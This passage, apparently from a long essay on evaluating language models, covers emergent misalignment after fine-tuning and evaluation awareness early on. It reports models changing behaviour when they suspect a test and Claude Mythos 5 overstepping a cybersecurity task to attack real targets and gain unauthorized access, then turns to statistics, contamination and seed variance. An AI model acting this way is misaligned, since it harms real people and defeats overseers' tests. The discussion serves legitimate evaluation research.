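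Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf looked for such a character in a model with 14 billion weights. The model processed the same text twice, once with an instruction presenting the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction presenting the speaker as cautious. Nadaf derived a small set of directions from the differences between the model's internal states. When these directions were removed throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers was 0% instead of 27.7%, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the chosen directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behavior that normally causes broad misalignment, which may be why the broad misalignment did not appear.

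The security-course control also gave a different result in this model. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the course version. The contrast Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o evidently does not appear in every model.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the explanation based on a character. Using each model as it was before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between its internal state for each of 822 prompts from chatbot conversations and its average state for the training prompts. The greater the distance, the less malicious the answers became after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. They found no such pattern when they instead instructed models to play an evil character.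 They also found that the same content produced about half as many misaligned answers when the training data presented it as code instead of advice.

The correlation of −0.73 is somewhat inflated because it comes from the layer that gave the best result for each combination. In three of the four training sets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a harmful answer. Insecure code was the exception, so open-endedness cannot be the whole explanation.

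The two explanations may both be partly right. Fine-tuning could strengthen an existing character, with a larger effect on prompts that resemble the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal states before fine-tuning predict how aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. If the effect fades as prompts become less like the training data, the model has acquired something broader than a habit but less uniform than a principle, and a test's result depends on how closely its questions resemble that data.

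### When the model recognizes a test

A situation can be missing from the training data and still look like a test. When a model recognizes this, researchers call it "evaluation awareness". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

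Anthropic used a narrower measure, examining the model's internal states during automated audits and counting the cases in which awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

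Without that information, neither figure tells us how the model behaves in ordinary use. Let *s* be the share of situations in which a model suspects a test, *a* its rate of misconduct when it does, and *b* its rate when it does not. The overall rate is:

s a + (1 − s) b

Suppose, with invented rates, that a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests but only 10% of real situations. If it misbehaves in 0.1% of the cases where it suspects a test and 5% of the others, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.3%, while the rate in use will be 4.5%. If those two misbehavior rates are swapped, because a model that suspects a test takes the situation for fiction and becomes less careful, testers will measure 4.8% and the rate in use will be 0.6%. If suspicion has no effect on behavior, or is just as common in use, it does not make the tests misleading.

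Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In one of AISI's security tests in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI deliberately left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations.

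AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that it was being tested therefore does not fully explain its conduct. They found similar results in models from other companies and recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

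The model may also have better grounds for its mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The harm was real, but these cases are weaker evidence of how the models would treat systems they had reason to think were real.

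Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. More realistic tests could help settle the question, and Anthropic revised its auditing tool Petri in January 2026 partly to make its tests more realistic. A more direct test would give a model pairs of situations that offer the same temptation but differ in how artificial they look. If the model behaves the same way in both, even though its internal states show that it suspects a test in only one, its good behavior is probably not due to awareness of the test.

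## How much does a pass or a failure prove?

A pass is strong evidence that a model has learned a rule only if a model without the rule would probably have failed. To judge this, a tester compares how probable the result would be with and without the rule.

Suppose that a model with the plural rule passes an item such as "wug" with probability 0.9, because it occasionally slips, and that a model without the rule passes with probability 0.5. A pass is then 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as probable if the model has the rule. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. For independent items the ratios multiply, so ten passes give:

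(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 357

Ten passes therefore favor the rule by about 357 to 1. Nine passes and one failure would favor it by only about 40 to 1, because a failure is five times as likely without the rule as with it.

Now suppose the model without the rule copies the plural of the most similar word it knows. It will nearly always turn "bocket" into "bockets", so its pass rate might be 0.85. Against this competing explanation, the same ten passes favor the rule by only (0.9 / 0.85)¹⁰, or about 1.8 to 1.

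The probability that the model has the rule depends on both the likelihood ratio and how plausible the rule was before the test. If the odds were 1 to 100 beforehand, a ratio of 357 raises them to about 3.6 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodists, who only compare hypotheses by their likelihood ratios, and only when the likelihoods are completely objective. Tests of language models rarely meet that condition, since somebody has to estimate the 0.85. The best estimate comes from building the competing explanation as a working model and running it on the same items, as Hofmann and colleagues did for "-ity" and "-ness".

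### Why the choice of items matters more than their number

Let *q* be the pass rate of a model without the rule. If the model under test does have the rule, each item adds on average this much to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

0.9 ln(0.9 / q) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / (1 − q))

Reaching 357 to 1 takes a total of ln 357, or about 5.9. The table shows roughly how many independent items that requires.

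| Pass rate without the rule | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 540 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 3 or 4 |

A pass rate of 0.1 is possible only when the rule and the shortcut lead to different answers. Four items where the answers differ are stronger evidence than 500 where they nearly always agree.

Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post about work by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, states the general principle that results agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of exposing a flaw in it. In one experiment it describes, people and image networks learned to sort objects whose category depended on how their parts were arranged. The networks seemed to do as well as people until the researchers kept the parts and changed the arrangement, for example by moving the upper part below the lower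 one. People then changed their answers but the networks did not, a difference that testing more items with the original arrangements would never have revealed.

Bowers gives a more recent example in a comment on the post. In 159 of 160 experiments, Centaur, a model of human behavior, predicted people's responses in withheld data better than existing cognitive models did. But when Bowers and colleagues changed the material in a memory test, Centaur could often recall 256 digits, while people recall about seven. That one test is stronger evidence against the claim that Centaur remembers as people do than the 159 successes are for it.

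### Items that repeat one another

The likelihood ratios multiply only if the items are independent, and the items seldom are. Whatever makes a model produce "bockets" will probably make it produce "capkins" and "rospitals" too. In the extreme case, a model passes either all ten items or none, so ten passes are no stronger evidence than one, and the ratio is 1.8 instead of 357.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on real benchmarks. He used the standard error, which indicates how far a measured accuracy typically lies from the accuracy over all possible questions of that kind. For *n* questions with scores *sᵢ* and an average score *s̄*, the correction is:

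SE²(grouped) = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different questions from the same group. If a model tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP gave about as much information as a test with one ninth as many independent questions. In MGSM, which contains the same math problems in several languages, the error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. Invented words that share a template also form groups, so a tester should report the number of templates as well as the number of words.

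The usual error bars are also unreliable for small tests. The standard formula for the standard error of an accuracy s̄ on n items is √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), which gives exactly 0 when a model passes ten items out of ten. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 75% would pass all ten about 6% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against these error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, which includes most of the invented-word tests described so far.

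### Was the case really absent?

A model can also pass because it has already seen the answer. In *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) illustrate this by imagining Berko's test with the word "slug" in place of "wug".

They thought COGS, which tests known words in positions withheld from training, had this flaw when used on pretrained models, because pretraining has already exposed such models to "hedgehog" in every position. They therefore replaced the 21 controlled words and fine-tuned T5, a Google model pretrained on a trillion tokens, on the altered sentences. Some versions used invented strings such as "bahufowu" and "dvalcxw". Others used tokens newly added to the vocabulary, whose vectors were random, close to the average of the existing vectors, or taken from unused entries.

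Accuracy on the full test was 83% with real words and 64–69% with invented strings. With new tokens, it fell to 32% for random vectors and 6% for the other two kinds. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier results had substantially overestimated the model's ability to generalize.

They also tested the replacement words in the position where they had appeared in training, which separates the difficulty of the word from that of the new position. The table gives accuracy in percent, excluding test sentences with new structures.

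| Controlled words | Familiar position | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97 | 96 |
| Invented strings | 70–78 | 74–80 |
| New tokens, random vectors | 79 | 37 |
| New tokens, average or unused vectors | 38–40 | 7 |

T5 was less accurate with invented strings because it handled them worse in any position, and the new position did not lower its accuracy further. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that T5 had relied on remembering "hedgehog" as an object. Position did matter a great deal when the test used new tokens instead. The same ability therefore looks intact or badly damaged depending on how the tester represents the word, and the results for new tokens raise the question of whether a failure can mislead as much as a pass.

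### How much of a model's text is copied?

A model that is judged by the text it writes may have copied that text from its training data. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023), argue that a well-formed sentence is clear evidence of a learned pattern only if it is also new. They had four models each continue 1,000 passages, then searched the training data for every sequence of words in the results. For comparison, they ran the same search on the human-written continuations.

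In text generated by the three models trained on Wikipedia, 2–3% of the two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17–22% and 31%. For all four models, most sequences of five or more words were new, and for sequences longer than six words, the models copied less than the human writers did. GPT-2, the largest of the four, also coined words such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness", but it sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words from its training data.

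Copying is thus a poor general explanation for what these models write, but it can still explain any particular passage, so the tester has to check that passage. The settings for choosing the next word also affect how original the text is, and every setting that made the text more original also made it worse. The search looked for identical sequences, so it cannot detect a reworded source.

### Ways to make sure that a case is new

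Searching the training data works best for invented strings. Kim and colleagues could confirm that "bahufowu" did not occur in T5's training data, but finding every sentence with a hedgehog as its object would require analyzing the grammar of the whole collection. Searching for equivalent content is harder still. Spiesberger and colleagues combined all the standard filters they tested and removed 11% of the known equivalents for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Their own search used a language model as a judge, which missed 30% of one type of CodeForces match in a human-labeled sample.

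Filtering training data can miss even exact copies of test cases. At least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in the benchmark ZebraLogic appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's training sets, although the model's developers had filtered the data. They have since corrected the error. Outsiders can search for such copies only when the training data is public, and the developers of most leading models do not publish theirs.

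A tester without access to the training data can write items after the model's training has ended. This excludes exact copies, but a new item may still be an old problem in new words. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about four in 10,000 items in real training data are equivalent to benchmark questions. When they fine-tuned models on reworded MuSR questions at that rate, accuracy on other, unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, less than in the gains described earlier. Training on texts that resembled the questions but did not contain the same problems had almost no effect. New items also lose their value once someone publishes them, because the next model may train on them.

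Adding a new token to a finished model guarantees that the token was absent from training. However, the model may then fail because of the token's vector, as the results for T5 show.

Training a model from scratch gives the most control. The tester could delete the case from an ordinary collection of text, but Oba and colleagues point out that this would mean removing every word that shares a stem or a fragment with the target, which could distort the rest of the language. Inserting invented words, as they did, avoids this but limits scale. Their collection had 16 million words, tens of thousands of times fewer than T5 was trained on. For some kinds of grammar, their models failed even after repeated training on sentences that differed from the test sentences only in the words around the invented one. Larger models might well have learned from the same sentences, so the failure may not apply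 to them.

### When the input is too strange

A failure is evidence against a rule only if a model with the rule would probably have passed. Kim and colleagues found a reason to doubt that it would when the test uses new tokens with random vectors. They fine-tuned a small pretrained T5 and an identical network without pretraining on COGS, using such tokens. Both learned the training examples with the new tokens perfectly, but the network without pretraining reached 75% on the full test and the pretrained one only 28%.

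Pretraining had probably adapted the network to vectors of a certain kind, and the model did not apply what it had learned to the new vectors. It is hard to believe that reading a trillion tokens of English left the model knowing less about subjects and objects than reading nothing would have. The larger T5 could write the new tokens, since about 97% of its answers contained at least one, but the answers were still wrong.

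The strangeness of the vectors does not explain all the results, because vectors close to the average of real ones did worse than random ones. The near-average vectors may have failed because all the new words started with nearly the same vector. Kim and colleagues conclude from the variation in results that T5 does not manipulate words as symbols, since a system that did would do equally well with any vector once it had learned the word. Both conclusions can be true, because the model may be able to use an unfamiliar word correctly when it consists of familiar letters and still lack a procedure that works for any symbol.

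### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a competent student may fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to language models by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers use the distinction mostly to explain away models' successes and should also apply it to their failures.

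A test question may require a skill unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment in which researchers asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a model can track a person's false belief. A model that has only learned to continue text may not answer in the required format, but it may still give the right continuation a higher probability.

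A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. One experimental model can repeat an internal processing step as often as the tester allows. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ... were too big". It preferred "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks" with more. Memorized answers can also interfere with a general method that a network has learned. Small networks that learn a form of addition, for example, can keep making mistakes until further training removes those answers.

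### When does an excuse count?

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we may still credit a model with an ability after a failure if we have a plausible explanation that is better than a lack of the ability. For example, a model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because words are split into tokens. But this defense can excuse any failure, because a determined defender can always suggest that the prompt was confusing or that some other process interfered. Without a test for which explanation is better, each side will prefer its own.

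Research on human language provides a good model for interpreting failures. People struggle with sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", which linguists attribute to limited working memory instead of a missing rule. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) justify this explanation by pointing out that it also accounts for why the difficulty grows with each added clause, appears in reaction times, and can change when a pronoun replaces the innermost noun. A plainly ungrammatical string such as "John ate apple the" shows none of these effects.

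Ziv and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect the same of language models, because more time or memory would not change how they handle such sentences. This expectation has proved wrong for some other tasks, as the model with the glow sticks shows. There is also evidence that test conditions matter for nested sentences. In earlier research, people outperformed language models on them, but the people got instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the test. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

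An excuse for a failed test can be turned into a prediction and checked, as a dispute about analogies shows. Language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but much worse when the puzzle used an alphabet in a scrambled order. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. If the defenders are right, a model that can run a counting program should do well on the scrambled puzzles, and a model that fails at counting should do equally badly on a counting task that involves no analogy. If neither happens, the defenders can no longer attribute the failures to counting.

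A failure is evidence that a model lacks a rule only if models without the rule fail more often than models with it. Suppose a confusing format makes models fail 80% of the time whether or not they have the rule. A failure then provides no evidence either way. Suppose that after the tester corrects the format, models with the rule fail 10% of the time and models without it fail 70% of the time. A failure is now 7 times as likely from a model without the rule as from one with it, and a pass is 3 times as likely from a model with the rule as from one without it.

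The correction must not supply the missing ability. Examples in a prompt may bring out an ability the model already has, but they may also teach it a pattern that is good enough to pass the test. The tester can check this by giving the same help to a model known to lack the ability, or by using test items for which the pattern in the examples gives the wrong answer.

### One training run may not represent the method

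Even a sound test of one model may be weak evidence about other models trained in the same way. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, which developers fix with a number called the seed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

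All 100 BERT models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentences of the kind they were trained on. The researchers also tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. A model that treats any two sentences with the same words as implying each other gets all of these pairs wrong. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so someone who had trained only one of the models could have reported almost any result in that range as a fact about BERT.

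The training data matters as much as chance does. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. In the training questions, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main one. The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary writes "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

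All 50 runs scored 100% on familiar kinds of sentence, whatever the training data. On sentences where the two rules differ, every run with stable accuracy ended at either 0% or 100%, and the others kept swinging between the rules during training. When the rest of the training data contained no clauses in the middle of a sentence, none of the 50 runs learned the correct rule. When most of the rest contained such clauses, runs usually learned the correct rule. With certain mixtures, the rule a run learned depended on the random seed, so an average of 50% over those runs would describe almost none of the stable ones.

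Larger models may vary less. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained each one 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the 0.5-billion-weight model split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The runs of the 1.5-billion-weight model all scored near or above 25%. The gap between the two groups mostly reflects whether a run learned to answer in the right format. Complete training runs could differ more, because the researchers reset only the last layers.

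*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the predictions of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, only the larger models became more alike again. Predictions agreed less reliably for rare words than for common ones, which suggests that tests on unfamiliar words measure behavior that is less stable across seeds.

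Models that behave similarly can also rely on different mechanisms. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), versions of a small Pythia model with different seeds learned to interpret ambiguous words in much the same way during training, but the components responsible were in different layers. If removing a component destroys an ability in one training run, a tester therefore cannot assume that the same component matters in another.

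Some results are more stable. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds across more than 3,000 combinations of grammar test and training setup. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median difference between the best and worst seeds was only 0.02. But three runs can miss an uncommon outcome. If one run in ten learns a different rule, there is a 73% chance that none of the three will show it. Even if ten runs all pass, the method could still fail in up to a quarter of its runs, at the usual 95% confidence level.

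Developers can seldom afford to train a large model several times, so they usually test the model from a single run. Testing one model is enough to decide whether it is fit for use, but a claim about an architecture or training method needs repeated runs, at least at a smaller scale.

### Which control tests which explanation?

The table includes explanations from earlier parts of the discussion, such as Plate's objection that averaging alone could produce Elman's word classes.

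| Result | Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The model saw the case or an equivalent in training | Search the training data for matching content, or train a model on a controlled collection |
| Pass | The model copied a similar word | Use items for which the rule and the similar word give different answers |
| Pass | The model learned a partial rule | Vary the feature that was constant in training |
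| Pass | Averaging or the network's design produced the pattern | Run the same analysis on an untrained copy |
| Pass | A trained placeholder vector supplied the ability | Train the vector in an untrained copy, or draw it at random from a known category |
| Pass | Many items repeat one question | Group items by template and correct the standard error |
| Pass | The model recognized a test | Offer the same choice in situations that look more and less artificial |
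| Failure | The new word or vector is too strange | Test it in a familiar position, and compare strings with several kinds of vector |
| Failure | The answer format is the obstacle | Compare the probabilities of the possible continuations |
| Failure | The model had too little computation or no suitable tool | Allow more steps or provide the tool, and predict the improvement in advance |
| Failure | The tokens hide the relevant letters | Spell the same word with different tokens |
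| Change after a blank | The blank added information of its own | Repeat the test with a different kind of blank |
| Any | The result belongs to one training run | Repeat the training with other seeds |
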